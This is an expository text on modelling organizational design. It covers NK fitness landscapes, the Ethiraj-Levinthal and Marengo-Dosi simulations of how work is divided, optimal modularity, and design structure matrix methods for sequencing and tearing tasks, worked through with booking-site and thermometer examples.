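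The most general treatment is Ghafari, Castro Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima*. It measures the strength of interactions by a correlation, γ. Change one decision and note the effect on the payoff. Then go back, change some other decision, and try the first change again. γ is the correlation between the two effects, so it equals 1 when there are no dependencies and falls as they become stronger. For landscapes in which no decision or group of decisions has a special role, and in which payoffs follow a normal distribution, the expected number of peaks depends only on N and γ:

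expected peaks = 2^N × ∫ φ(x) Φ(x √((1 − γ)/(1 + γ)))^N dx

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. The formula gives one peak when γ = 1 and 2^N/(N + 1) peaks when γ = 0, which is the number for decisions that all depend on one another.

Ghafari and colleagues then keep γ constant and change how the interactions are arranged. Grouping them into separate blocks raises the number of peaks slightly, because the peaks of different blocks combine. Confining them to a small share of the decisions reduces the number sharply, because each decision that interacts with nothing has one best setting and adds no peaks. Moderate concentration can raise or lower the number, since it makes the rugged part of the landscape smaller but the interactions within it stronger.

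Most of the 2007 results fit this account. For every pattern in which each decision depends on exactly K others, γ equals 1 − K/(N − 1), so at K = 2 it is 0.82 for the centralized, random, local and block-diagonal patterns. At this value, the formula for the number of peaks gives about 12, close to the 10.7 that Rivkin and Siggelkow found for random placement. The block-diagonal pattern has somewhat more (16 by the exact formula), and the centralized pattern has far fewer.

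The dependent pattern is only an apparent exception. It has many more peaks than the blocks with the same number of marks, but its interactions are also much stronger by this measure. A change to decision 1 redraws three contributions, its own and those of decisions 11 and 12. After a change to any other decision, only decision 1's effect on its own contribution stays the same. γ is therefore only about 0.32, and the formula gives roughly 140 peaks, close to the simulated 129. The dependent and random patterns are equally interdependent by number of marks, but not by γ.

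Ghafari and colleagues also compared their formula with measured effects of genetic mutations. The average number of peaks was close to the prediction, but the landscapes covered only three to five mutations, and a model with separate blocks fitted almost as well.

### Dependencies as interaction effects

Rahmandad (2019), in *Interdependence, complementarity, and ruggedness of performance landscapes*, questions how the NK model turns dependencies into payoffs and proposes an alternative that resembles the regression equations empirical researchers use. The payoff is a sum of terms, one for each decision and one for each group of interacting decisions, with the size of each term drawn at random. These landscapes are much smoother. With 14 decisions and every possible interaction, they have about 27 peaks on average, compared with 1,092 in the NK model. The alternative model can reproduce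 any NK landscape, but only if many terms cancel one another almost exactly, which rarely happens by chance.

For 12 decisions at the second-lowest level of interaction, Rahmandad finds six peaks on average. In the NK model at K = 2, only the centralized and hierarchical patterns average fewer than six. In both models, more interaction means more peaks, but the number rises far more slowly in Rahmandad's and soon levels off. The very high counts from 2007 therefore depend partly on the assumption that changing one decision redraws the whole contribution of every decision it affects.

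Rahmandad's model has no direct counterpart to the contrast between the centralized and dependent patterns, because an interaction effect in a smooth payoff function has no direction. If more of one activity raises the return to another, more of the second raises the return to the first by the same amount.

The model captures whether two choices support or undermine each other, which the marks in a dependency matrix leave out. Two choices are complementary when increasing one raises the value of increasing the other. *Interdependence, Complementarity, and Ruggedness of Performance Landscapes* reports that when all the choices are complementary, a landscape rarely has more than two peaks, and the number of peaks declines as decisions are added. The choices in the two-peaked booking site example are complementary, because storing exact times makes it more worthwhile to compare bookings for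 overlap.

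## Splitting work too finely or too coarsely: the Ethiraj-Levinthal simulations

Units that each pursue their own payoff can keep undoing one another's work without end. Suppose that unit 1 controls decision 1 and does better when the two settings match, while unit 2 controls decision 2 and does better when they differ. These invented contributions fit that description:

| Decision 1 | Decision 2 | C_1 (unit 1) | C_2 (unit 2) | Payoff P |
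|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |

At 00, unit 2 can raise its contribution from 0.7 to 0.8 by switching decision 2, which gives 01. Unit 1 then switches decision 1 to match, which gives 11. Unit 2 switches again (10), unit 1 matches it again (00), and the cycle repeats. Each switch raises the contribution of the unit that makes it, but the payoff averages only 0.51 over the cycle. A single unit in charge of both decisions would reach 00 from any starting point and stay there. If the contributions are random numbers, as in the NK model, one in eight mutually dependent pairs cycles like this when different units control the two decisions.

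In a 2004 *Management Science* article, Ethiraj and Levinthal examined how much harm such conflicts do when designers guess the wrong number of units. A design is overmodular if it has more units than the true structure has modules, and undermodular if it has fewer. They concluded that designers who do not know the true structure should err toward integration, meaning fewer, larger units.

### Thirty decisions in five modules

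The simulated firm makes 30 decisions, grouped into five modules of six. Each decision depends on the other five in its module, which makes 150 dependencies within modules. The links between modules are few and run one way. In the article's example matrix, one decision in each module after the first depends on one decision in the module before it.

The designers do not know this structure. They cut the list of decisions into 1, 3, 5, 6, 10, 15 or 30 stretches of equal length and give each stretch to one unit. In each period, all units do the following at the same time:

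1. Pick one of their own decisions at random.
2. Work out how switching it would change the unit's own average contribution if everything else stayed the same.
3. Make the switch if that average would rise, and otherwise leave the decision alone.

Ethiraj and Levinthal ran each design 100 times, with new random contributions and a new random starting configuration each time. The third column below shows how many dependencies inside the true modules each design cuts.

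| Units | Decisions per unit | Within-module dependencies cut | Payoff at period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 0.663 (0.6847 by period 1,000) |
| 3 | 10 | 32 | Not significantly different from five units |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 0.680 |
| 6 | 5 | 70 | Not significantly different from five units |
| 10 | 3 | 90 | Significantly lower than five units |
| 15 | 2 | 120 | Significantly lower than five units |
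| 30 | 1 | 150 | Cycles between 0.565 and 0.575 |

Random configurations have an average payoff of 0.5, so the firms with 30 units made less than half the progress of those with five.

Using a single unit mainly slowed the search. A switch inside one module changes nothing outside it except the few contributions that the thin links affect, so it raises the firm's payoff in almost exactly the cases in which it raises the module's payoff. A single unit therefore accepts nearly the same changes as five units, but it tries one change per period instead of five. After 25 periods it had tried only 25 changes to a configuration of 30 decisions and was still far behind. According to the article's abstract, too much integration can also fix a firm on an inferior design too early, but in these runs the single unit eventually finished slightly above the level that five units reached.

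Overmodular designs do badly for a different reason. Suppose two units each control three of the six decisions in a module. Each switch redraws the contributions of all six decisions, but the unit making the switch considers only its own three, so the effect on the other three is random. The other unit then reacts, which changes the first unit's contributions in turn.

The search settles only at a configuration where no unit wants to change anything, and finer divisions leave fewer of these. As with local peaks, the probability that none of a unit's m possible switches in a module raises its total is 1/(m + 1). All the units that share the module must stop at the same one of its 64 configurations. Leaving aside the thin links, the expected number of stopping points per module is:

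- 64/7, or about 9.1, for one unit of six decisions
- 64/4^2, or 4, for two units of three
- 64/3^3, or about 2.4, for three units of two
- 64/2^6, or 1, for six units of one

An average of one stopping point per module means that some modules have several and others have none. A module with none never settles, and even when a module has one, its six units all move at once and can keep missing it. In single runs with 30 units, the payoff rose and fell in large waves. The range in the table is narrow only because the figures are averages over 100 runs.

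Such cycles also occur outside the NK model. *Problem-Solving Oscillations in Complex Engineering Projects* (Mihm, Loch and Huchzermeier, 2003) uses a different mathematical model, in which engineers make local decisions about the components of a design. Even when the components were simple, interdependence could make performance oscillate or drift towards poor designs. The remedies derived from the model include modularization, immediate communication and sharing preliminary information.

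A little disturbance between units can help, as it did in Rivkin and Siggelkow's firms without a chief executive. Kauffman, Macready and Dickinson (1994), in *Divide to Coordinate*, reported that a system with many conflicting constraints can perform better when each part optimizes only its own score. The gain seems small. Campbell, Feeney and colleagues (2008), in *Exploring modularity and hierarchy in the NK-landscape*, reran part of this work on a grid of 120 by 120 elements, each dependent on its K nearest neighbours, where lower scores are better. At K = 12, searching the grid as one unit gave a score of 0.315, dividing it into ten-by-ten squares gave 0.307, and making every element its own unit gave 0.472. At K = 4, no division beat the undivided search. They ran each setting only three times, but at K = 12 the loss from the finest division was nearly 20 times the gain from the best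 one.

### Copying modules between firms

Modular designs also allow firms to combine the best parts of several designs, which Ethiraj and Levinthal call recombination. They simulated ten firms with the same partition but different starting configurations. In each period, a firm could replace one unit's settings with those of the same unit in another firm. It could favour successful firms when choosing which to copy, compare the two versions of the unit and keep the better one, or do both. When the partition matched the true modules, keeping the better version of each unit raised payoffs quickly in the early periods, and local search added smaller gains later.

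When firms with wrong partitions copied but did not search, five units still did best, but the asymmetry reversed, with undermodular designs losing more than overmodular ones. A firm with a single unit can copy only another firm's entire configuration, so it can never do better than the best initial configuration. The best of ten random configurations has an expected payoff of about 0.58. A firm with five units can combine the best of ten versions of each module, for a payoff of about 0.68.

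When firms both searched locally and copied parts from other firms, overmodular designs again did worse. Firms with five units levelled off at a payoff of 0.718, and those with three units did not differ significantly from them. Firms with 15 or 30 units improved only slightly on their starting payoffs. Local search makes up for the weakness of copying in large units, but in very small units each process tends to undo the other's gains. A copied part is useful only if it works as well in its new firm as in the old one, and constant changes in the surrounding units make that unlikely.

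Ethiraj and Levinthal estimated that each unit too many lowered the payoff by 0.0075 and each unit too few by 0.0059. The difference per unit is small, but a firm can have many more surplus units than missing ones. If a firm with five modules makes its units five times too large, it has one unit, which is four too few and lowers the payoff by about 0.024. If it makes them five times too small, it has 25 units, which is 20 too many and lowers the payoff by about 0.15. The difference between the two estimates is less certain than the article suggests. Ethiraj and Levinthal got their t-value of 2.34 by dividing the difference between the coefficients by the difference between their standard errors. The usual test divides by the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, which is larger and so gives a smaller t-value.

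### The Itanium project

The article uses Intel's Itanium chip as an example. Engineers sped up signals in their own modules and upset the timing elsewhere, acting like the units in the model. In Ethiraj and Levinthal's interpretation, testing and integration used up the time saved by working in parallel.

Intel could not have escaped by recombining modules, because it had no rival versions of each module to choose from. The project cost an estimated $5 billion, and Intel and its partner Hewlett-Packard had committed to a single design. Makers of personal computers can recombine more easily because they can compare processors or disk drives in separate markets, but no such markets exist for the parts of the Windows operating system.

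The case shows how local improvements can disrupt a larger design, but it does not test the advice to err toward integration, because the evidence is one newspaper account with no comparable project that divided the work differently. Fewer and larger groups might have caught more of the timing conflicts or taken even longer. A single unit was hardly possible for a project of that size.

### When erring toward integration is good advice

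The cycling arises because each unit judges changes by its own payoff. In the opening example, unit 2 would never have left 00 if it had judged changes by the total payoff, although units that do so can get stuck in other ways. Fang and Kim (2018), in *The power and limits of modularity*, replicated the 2004 model alongside a rival one. They found that much of the rival's better performance came from changing several decisions at once, and that judging by the whole organization's payoff needs to be combined with such changes. They advise a manager who does not know whether the partition fits the task to let one unit at a time try several changes together, and to have someone responsible for the whole organization judge the result. This lets a firm keep its partition and change only how it searches and who approves the changes.

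The experiment also tests only some kinds of wrong partition. Because the units are equal stretches of the list, the wrong number of units usually puts boundaries in the wrong places too. Three units count as undermodular, yet they split two of the true modules. Six units, only one too many, cut 70 of the 150 dependencies, while ten units cut 90. Since six units did about as well as five, the harm is not proportional to the number of cuts. Ethiraj and Levinthal also tried units of unequal size, but left them out of the analysis because such designs confound the wrong number of units with the wrong assignment of decisions. The asymmetry they found therefore can't guide a designer who has the right number of units but has put some decisions in the wrong ones.

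A comparison at period 100 leaves out how quickly each design improved. At period 25, five units performed significantly better than every other design, with similar t-values for the gaps to one unit (17.3) and to 30 units (16.0). A firm that had to deliver its product at that point would have had no clear reason to prefer one unit to 30. *The Value and Costs of Modularity* (Brusoni, Marengo and colleagues, 2004) describes a similar trade-off, in which finer modules speed up the search but usually lock in worse solutions. *Two faces of decomposability in organizational search* (Chang, 2023) compares singles with albums in the music industry from 1995 to 2015. It proposes that making and judging parts separately lets firms try more alternatives but may leave them more exposed to errors of judgement.

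In the 2004 model, a unit with 30 decisions predicts how a switch will affect all 30 contributions as quickly and accurately as a unit with one decision predicts the effect on its own. Real teams become harder to run as they grow. Millhiser and Solow (2007), in *How Large Should a Complex System Be?*, modified the NK model so that a team's performance falls as its size increases. Whether a team should split then depends on its size, the interactions among its workers, the business environment and the leader's skill. If large units make mistakes or slow down, undermodular designs perform worse than in the 2004 results, and erring toward smaller units could sometimes be better.

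### Can designers find the true partition?

Firms can also correct a bad partition as they learn. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Bounded Rationality and the Search for Organizational Architecture*, simulated 100 firms that each started with a random partition of 30 decisions and then kept redrawing it. A department switches one of its decisions and observes whether the contributions of its other decisions change. Decisions whose contributions stay the same apparently belong elsewhere. They move to other departments, or form a new department if they make up at least half of the old one. If none of the contributions change, the switched decision moves instead. Two departments merge if a switch in each affects the other's performance.

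The direction of the links between the true modules mattered more than their number. When the links ran only one way, all 100 firms found the true partition, even if every decision in one module affected every decision in the next. With a few mutual links, most firms found it, but about six different partitions were still in use. With many mutual links, the firms never found it, and their partitions stayed about as varied as at the start.

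The merging rule probably explains much of this result. Two departments merge only if each affects the other, so one-way links never cause two true modules to merge. Mutual links can cause a merger, but the test for which decisions belong together then splits the merged department again. Ethiraj and Levinthal report that decisions with mutual links kept moving between departments, and they suggest that real firms that reorganize repeatedly may have mutual dependencies between departments. Under a different merging rule, one-way links might have had less of an advantage.

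Redrawing the partition helped firms even when they did not find the true one. With few links between modules, firms that kept their random partitions reached a payoff of 0.614 by period 100, while firms that redrew theirs levelled off at about 0.684. With many mutual links, local search achieved very little in firms with fixed partitions and somewhat more in firms that kept reorganizing.

The time needed to find the true partition grew roughly in proportion to the number of decisions, so the partition could change before the search found it. When the true structure had a 5% chance of changing each period, 25 to 35 partitions survived even in the easier cases. With 60 decisions and a 25% chance of change, firms that reorganized were no more likely to survive than firms that never did, and performance varied twice as much where firms reorganized. Unlike Itanium's leaders, the simulated designers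 can also see at once which decisions in a department respond to a change.

### Links between modules as protection against imitators

A few dependencies between modules can be worth keeping because they make a design harder to copy. Ethiraj, Levinthal and Roy (2008), in *The Dual Role of Modularity*, compared three structures with the same total number of dependencies: fully separate modules, nearly separate modules, and dependencies scattered at random. Simulated firms first improved by local search, then the weaker ones imitated the stronger. Local search produced similar gains with fully and nearly separate modules, and much smaller gains with scattered dependencies. Imitation eroded the leaders' advantage only when the modules were fully separate. A firm that expects to lead therefore does best with nearly separate modules, while a firm that expects to imitate benefits if the leaders'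 modules are fully separate.

Ethiraj and colleagues connect this result with IBM's System/360 computers, whose modular design sped up innovation. Baldwin and Clark had observed that IBM's dominance in computer hardware began to decline around the time modular designs spread, as other firms began selling devices that plugged into its machines.

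## Solutions that a division of labour cannot reach: the Marengo-Dosi models

Units that judge every change by its effect on the whole avoid the cycling that separate payoffs can cause, but they can still stop short of the best solution. The division of labour determines which changes each unit can propose, and the best solution may require a change that no unit can make alone. The economists Luigi Marengo and Giovanni Dosi built a series of models of this problem with several co-authors.

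### Blocks and reachable configurations

Marengo, Dosi and colleagues (2000), in *The Structure of Problem-Solving Knowledge and the Structure of Organisations*, describe a division of labour as a decomposition scheme, which is a list of blocks. A block is a set of decisions that one unit can change together, and every decision belongs to at least one block. A scheme whose blocks do not overlap is a partition. Search repeats three steps:

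1. Choose a block.
2. Change one or more of its decisions and leave all other decisions as they are.
3. Compare the whole new configuration with the whole old one, and keep the new one if it is at least as good.

A configuration is reachable from a starting point if some series of accepted changes leads to it.

The table below gives new, invented payoffs for the booking site. The first digit of each configuration is the setting of Tables and the second is the setting of Rules.

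| Configuration | Tables | Rules | Payoff of the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | Hourly slots | Slot lookup | 8 points |
| 01 | Hourly slots | Overlap check | 3 points |
| 10 | Exact times | Slot lookup | 3 points |
| 11 | Exact times | Overlap check | 10 points |

Suppose the site is at 00 and a different programmer controls each decision. Either programmer's change alone would lower the payoff from eight points to three, so neither makes a change and the search stops at 00. One programmer in charge of both decisions could change them together and reach 11. Rewarding the programmers for the success of the whole site would not help, because they already judge changes by their effect on the whole site.

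Whether a configuration is a local peak thus depends on how decisions are grouped into blocks. Here, 00 is a peak when the two decisions are in separate blocks but not when they share one. Frenken, Marengo and Valente (1999), in *Interdependencies, nearly-decomposability and adaptation*, accordingly treat ruggedness as dependent on both the payoffs and the way people search.

Marengo and Dosi (2005), in *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving*, give an example with three decisions. From best to worst, the eight configurations rank 100, 010, 110, 011, 001, 000, 111, 101. If each decision is its own block, both 100 and 010 are local peaks. A search that starts at 010, 011 or 001 always ends at 010, and only a search that starts at 100 is certain to end at 100. If decisions 1 and 2 form one block and decision 3 another, 010 is no longer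 a local peak, because the larger block can move from 010 straight to 100. A search can then reach the optimum from every starting point, even though the work is still divided between two units. Pairing decision 3 with either of the others would leave 010 as a local peak.

People can also escape such traps by describing the problem differently. On the booking site, one decision could be whether Tables and Rules match, and the other whether the site uses hourly slots or exact times. Switching from slots to exact times would then change both settings at once, from 00 to 11. Marengo and colleagues prove that every problem has a description under which changing one decision at a time reaches the optimum. Their general method is to number all the configurations from worst to best, which requires knowing the answer in advance. Even in the easy case of the booking site, someone needs the authority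 to change the tables and the rules together.

### How large must the blocks be?

The size of a scheme is the number of decisions in its largest block. Marengo and Dosi look for the smallest scheme under which the optimum is reachable from every starting point. A single block containing all the decisions always works, and sometimes no smaller scheme does. If the second-best configuration differs from the best in every decision, as 00 differs from 11, the search can move from the second-best to the best only if one block contains all the decisions.

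To find the smallest scheme, Marengo and Dosi start with one decision per block, check whether every configuration has a path to the optimum, merge blocks if any configuration does not, and repeat. This requires ranking all the configurations, so finding the right division is harder than solving the problem. They conclude that we cannot assume that people know the right division. That is convincing for a problem that people solve once, but a firm that designs many similar products may learn from earlier ones which decisions belong together.

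In NK landscapes, even when each decision is influenced by only one or two others, guaranteeing that a search reaches the optimum usually requires a block containing all or nearly all the decisions. This is a strict test, because a scheme fails if there is even one starting point from which it cannot reach the optimum. Many of Rivkin and Siggelkow's simulated searches still found the optimum by changing one decision at a time.

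Working in the right order can reduce the size of the blocks. Suppose that the best setting of decision 1 is the same whatever the others are, that the best setting of decision 2 is clear once decision 1 is right, and so on up to decision 5. Someone who settles them in that order never needs to change two together, while people who work on them in parallel cannot separate them. Order made little difference when Frenken and colleagues measured the required block size in 100 random landscapes with 12 decisions and K well below its maximum. The average was 11.89 for parallel work and 11.60 for work in sequence.

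Accepting a good solution instead of the optimum makes a bigger difference. Marengo and Dosi generated 100 random problems with 12 decisions for which only a single block of all 12 decisions guaranteed the optimum. When they accepted any configuration in the top few per cent, much smaller blocks were enough. They estimate that each decision removed from the largest block halves the search time, because it halves the number of settings to try. But the estimate leaves out repeated work. In the three-decision example, a search that starts at 111 may settle the block of two, then decision 3, and then have to return to the block of two.

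### Fast divisions and good divisions

Marengo and Dosi studied a problem of 12 decisions that could be solved with certainty only by searching all 12 as a single block. They compared that search with one that treated each decision as its own block. In a typical run, the search with one-decision blocks was well ahead during the first 180 trials but soon got stuck for good. The single-block search kept improving and found the optimum after more than 3,000 trials.

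Marengo and colleagues also tested intermediate block sizes, giving 180 simulated searchers a problem with three independent blocks of four decisions. Equal numbers of searchers divided the 12 decisions into blocks of one, two, three, four, six or 12. Those with blocks of one, two or three soon stopped improving, and all those with blocks of four found the optimum. Those with blocks of six improved more slowly, and some got stuck because their scheme split the problem's middle block. Those with one block of 12 improved slowly but steadily.

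Brusoni and colleagues modelled a problem of 40 decisions that fall into independent blocks of five. After 10,000 trials, enough to test at most one in 110 million of the possible configurations, all 100 searchers that worked in blocks of five had found the optimum, while none that worked in blocks of one or ten had. But the searchers with one-decision blocks were far ahead early on, which matters if competition removes those that fall behind.

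### Can competition correct a poor division?

The economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that competition can replace deliberate optimization, because inefficient firms do not survive. Marengo and Dosi object that competition can choose only among solutions that somebody has produced. Suppose one firm sells the booking site's tables, another sells its rules, and all customers use 00. A new supplier of tables with exact times would find no buyers, because its product would reduce a customer's payoff to three points. A new supplier of overlap checks would fail for the same reason. Customers in each market choose the better component given the other, so 11 never appears.

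The objection also applies to transaction cost theory, which Ronald Coase and Oliver Williamson developed. The theory compares the costs of management with those of using the market to explain whether a firm makes a component or buys it. Marengo and Dosi point out that it takes the boundaries between components as given, although firms drew many of those boundaries when they divided their work.

Yet a new firm that made both parts could sell 11 and take all the customers. The argument therefore needs a reason why such firms do not appear or last. The simulations suggest that they may improve too slowly to survive. In these simulated contests, the searchers with the worst payoffs disappeared at regular intervals, and copies of successful ones replaced them. The copies used the same blocks but started from new random configurations.

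| Simulation | Structure of the problem | Competing block sizes | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marengo and colleagues | 12 decisions in independent blocks of two, three, four or six | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12 | 30 of 180 every 10 trials | Matching blocks tended to dominate |
| Marengo and colleagues | 12 decisions that only a single block can solve with certainty | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12 | 30 of 180 every 10 trials | Smaller blocks displaced the single block |
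| Frenken and colleagues | Three blocks of four, with one link from each to the next | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12 | 30 of 180 every 10 trials | Blocks of four beat the single block, and blocks of three were also common |
| Brusoni and colleagues | 40 decisions in independent blocks of five | 1, 5, 10 | 20 of 300 every 50 trials | Blocks of one won |

Competition selected the right division in the first case, so the argument does not hold for every problem with dependencies. In the third case it favoured a scheme that ignored a few links, as one would expect from Simon's account of near-decomposability. The last case is the strongest evidence against relying on competition, because the right blocks lost even though they were small. The simulations differ in the number of decisions and in how harshly they replaced searchers, so they do not show why the right blocks won in one and lost in another.

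The replacement rule also favours quick starters. A copy inherits its parent's scheme for dividing the work but none of its progress, whereas a real firm's imitators can also copy its product. In another contest, Marengo and Dosi found that several schemes coexisted for a long time, but some variety was certain because five organizations with random schemes entered every ten trials.

Specialization can give small blocks a further competitive advantage. Marengo and colleagues let searchers at a local peak gain from practice, with larger gains for those using smaller blocks. Small blocks then tended to dominate even on problems that needed large ones.

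The evidence outside the simulations consists of examples. Marengo and Dosi note that most industries begin with firms that do nearly everything themselves and split up as they grow. Their model offers an explanation, which is that firms need large blocks to find a good design early on, but smaller blocks can usually improve the chosen design faster. Brusoni and colleagues suggest, "in a rather speculative manner", that speed helped Microsoft and Intel's modular personal computers beat Apple's more integrated ones. Neither case rules out other explanations, such as lower prices.

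Frequent changes in payoffs reverse the advantage of small blocks. The more often Marengo and Dosi redrew the ranking of configurations, the larger the blocks of the winning organizations were, even when the decisions were completely independent. Brusoni and colleagues explain that a change can leave a firm with a very poor configuration. Changing one decision then gains little, while changing many at once will probably bring the payoff back to about average. They consider this evidence against Baldwin and Clark's view that modular designs are especially useful in uncertain conditions. But changing many decisions at once helps mainly when the current configuration is worse than a random one, and few changes in a real market would make a working product that bad.

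### How many modules make search fastest?

Frenken and Mendritzki (2011), in *Optimal modularity*, calculate the number of modules that minimizes the time to find the optimum. They assume that modules affect one another only through interface standards, which are extra decisions with no value of their own. A designer fixes the standards, the modules' teams try all their settings in parallel, and the designer then tries the next set of standards.

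Nine interdependent binary decisions take 2^9 = 512 periods to search as a whole. With three standards and three modules of three decisions, there are eight settings of the standards, each of which takes eight periods, for a total of 64. Nine standards and nine modules of one decision would take 512 × 2 = 1,024 periods, longer than no division at all. For N decisions, M modules and M standards, the time is

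T = 2^M × 2^(N/M) = 2^(M + N/M)

which is lowest when M is the square root of N. With 100 decisions the best number of modules is ten, which takes 2^20 periods, or about a million. Five modules and 20 modules both take 2^25, so having half as many as the best number costs the same as having twice as many.

Frenken and Mendritzki nevertheless advise erring towards too much modularity. Their advice concerns the number of levels in a version of the model with modules inside modules. For 100 decisions, their formula gives about a million periods with two levels, 6,000 with five and 59,000 with ten, ignoring the requirement that modules contain whole numbers of decisions.

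This seems to contradict Ethiraj and Levinthal's advice to err toward integration, but the two models make different assumptions. In Frenken and Mendritzki's model, the modules always match the dependencies, and someone coordinates the standards. In Ethiraj and Levinthal's model, the boundaries may be wrong, and nobody coordinates changes that affect several units. Frenken and Mendritzki's calculation also leaves out the time needed to design the standards. The best modular design is typically somewhat worse than the best design without modules, though the difference becomes negligible in very large systems.

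### Widening the search in steps

Designers can also begin with part of a problem and gradually add the rest. When Team New Zealand designed a yacht for the America's Cup, it first concentrated on the hull, tried only simple keels, and ignored the mast and sails. Baumann and Siggelkow, in *Dealing with Complexity*, simulate this approach with eight decisions that all depend on one another. A design team starts with some of the decisions and judges changes only by the contributions of those decisions. When it finds no further improvement, it adds more decisions and resumes. By the end, it controls all eight decisions and judges changes by their combined contribution.

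| Order in which the team takes on decisions | Final payoff as a share of the global peak |
|---|---|
| All eight at once | 0.860 |
| Four, then four | 0.864 |
| Three one at a time, then five | 0.864 |
| Five, then three one at a time | 0.875 |
| All eight one at a time | 0.876 |

On average over 10,000 landscapes, teams that added one decision at a time found the global peak in 6.96% of cases, compared with 5.35% for teams that considered everything from the start.

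The gain comes from temporarily ignoring the rest of the design. On the booking site, suppose that Tables contributes one of the eight points at 00 and two of the three points at 10. A programmer who looks only at Tables will move from 00 to 10, although this harms the site. Once the programmer also considers Rules and judges by the whole site's score, both going back to 00 for eight points and going on to 11 for ten are improvements. Trying them in random order gives an even chance of reaching 11, which was impossible under the rule that the whole must never get worse. When Baumann and Siggelkow made teams judge by the whole from the start while still adding decisions in steps, the gain disappeared.

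The benefit was greatest when teams began with the decisions that influence many others and left those that depend on many others until last. It was smaller for teams that could change two or three decisions at once, since they were less likely to get stuck anyway. Widening the search also takes longer. Teams that added one decision at a time evaluated 50.7 alternatives on average, compared with 13.4 for teams that started with all eight, and could lose their advantage under time pressure.

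## Design structure matrices: ordering and grouping tasks

Marengo and Dosi's procedure for finding the right division of labour begins by ranking every possible solution, which no real project can do. Engineers work with much less information. They list the tasks and record which ones depend on which in a design structure matrix. They then reorder the tasks to produce a schedule, or group them to produce a partition.

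### Where the marks come from

Most matrices come from interviews and project documents. Eppinger, Whitney and colleagues (1993), in *A Model-Based Method for Organizing Tasks in Product Development*, estimate that an engineer or manager who knows the whole process needs about a month to chart 50 tasks or design parameters. For a powertrain component at General Motors, they started from the company's process diagrams, which drew on interviews at many levels of the organization. For a car's brake system, they interviewed only engineers and asked each one which parameters they had to know before setting another.

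A matrix of tasks leaves out many technical details. The matrix of brake parameters left out managers' decisions, such as what to do when a design cannot meet its main constraints. Some of the most important redesign loops included those decisions, so Eppinger and colleagues want to combine tasks and parameters in one matrix.

Thebeau (2001), in *Knowledge Management of System Interfaces and Interactions for Product Development Processes*, built a design structure matrix of an elevator system with 61 elements. Thebeau listed the functions an elevator must perform and checked the list against scenarios of normal operation and failure, which revealed missing functions, mostly related to failures and code requirements. Thebeau then matched each function to a physical element and marked which elements interact, but warned that the matrix was neither complete nor fully correct.

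Software can fill in a matrix when the dependencies are explicit. *Coordinating integration of multidisciplinary design analysis and optimisation codes* (2026) applies matrices to programs for designing fusion reactors and notes that current frameworks can derive a matrix from each model's inputs and outputs. This method misses any dependency that does not pass through an input or output, such as the Itanium groups' competition for chip area.

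### Putting tasks in order

Suppose a small firm is developing an electronic thermometer and has six tasks:

- A: write the specification
- B: design the casing (needs A and C)
- C: lay out the circuit board (needs B)
- D: write the software (needs A)
- E: test the software on the board (needs C and D)
- F: apply for certification (needs E)

The matrix on the left lists the tasks in an arbitrary order. A mark above the diagonal means a task depends on one further down the list, so someone must start with a guess and may have to redo the work.

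```
As first listed          Reordered

    E C F B A D              A D B C E F
E   - x . . . x          A   - . . . . .
C   . - . x . .          D   x - . . . .
F   x . - . . .          B   x . - x . .
B   . x . - x .          C   . . x - . .
A   . . . . - .          E   . x . x - .
D   . . . . x -          F   . . . . x -
```

Sequencing means reordering the rows and columns together so that as many marks as possible fall below the diagonal. The *Design Structure Matrices Tutorial* gives a procedure that works by hand:

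1. Look for an empty row. A needs nothing from the other tasks, so it goes first. Delete its row and column. D's row is now empty, so D goes next.
2. Look for an empty column. No task needs F, so it goes last. Delete it too. E's column is now empty, so E goes just before F.
3. B and C remain, and neither has an empty row or column. B needs C and C needs B, so they form a loop. Treat them as one block and place it between D and E.

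D and the block do not depend on each other, so the firm can write the software while it designs the casing and the board. The schedule is A, then B and C together, with D in parallel, then E, then F. Only one mark remains above the diagonal, and swapping B and C would replace it with another.

For larger matrices, a computer finds the loops. *Sequencing a DSM*, which uses the opposite layout and so moves the marks above the diagonal, compares several methods. One multiplies the matrix by itself repeatedly. If a task's diagonal entry in the nth power of the matrix is not zero, a path of n steps leads from the task back to itself. But that path may go around a shorter loop more than once, so a nonzero entry in the fourth power does not always mean there is a loop of four tasks. A search algorithm that Robert Tarjan published in 1972 avoids this problem, and its running time grows in proportion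 to the number of tasks and dependencies. Lattix's *Applying Algorithms* describes a similar method in a commercial tool for software, which groups the parts of each loop and then orders the groups.

Eppinger and colleagues point out that the blocks are unique, so every correct method finds the same ones. Methods can differ only in how they order parallel tasks and the tasks inside a block. But the blocks are only as reliable as the data. If the certifier's findings may force a change to the thermometer's specification, A also depends on F, and that one extra mark turns all six tasks into a single loop.

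### Breaking a loop with an assumption

Conventional planning methods such as the critical path assume that tasks can follow one another without loops. In *The design structure system*, Steward (1981) argued that designers of complex systems must instead plan how to repeat work and where to use estimates. Eppinger and colleagues warn against simply merging each loop into one large task, because this hides the hardest part of the design.

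Engineers can start work on a loop by tearing it, which means making an assumption in place of a dependency. The dependency still exists, so someone must check the assumption later. *Tearing a DSM* recommends making as few assumptions as possible and confining them to the smallest blocks, because designers repeat inner loops most often. No known method quickly finds the smallest number of tears for every large matrix.

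The thermometer needs only one tear, but the firm must choose between guessing the board's size and guessing the casing's. Eppinger and colleagues describe a model that can help, in which people work on the tasks in a loop one at a time and each result may force them to repeat another task. Suppose the casing takes two weeks and the board takes four, including when someone has to redo them. A new board layout forces a casing redesign with probability 0.2, and a new casing forces a board redesign with probability 0.6. Let R_B be the expected number of weeks from starting work on the casing to leaving the loop, once both tasks have had a first attempt. Let R_C be the expected number of weeks from starting work on the board, once a casing design exists. Then

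R_B = 2 + 0.6 × R_C

R_C = 4 + 0.2 × R_B

Both come to five weeks. Starting with the casing therefore takes 2 + 5 = 7 weeks on average, and starting with the board takes 4 + 5 = 9. The firm should guess the board's size and design the casing first, because that guess is less likely to cause rework.

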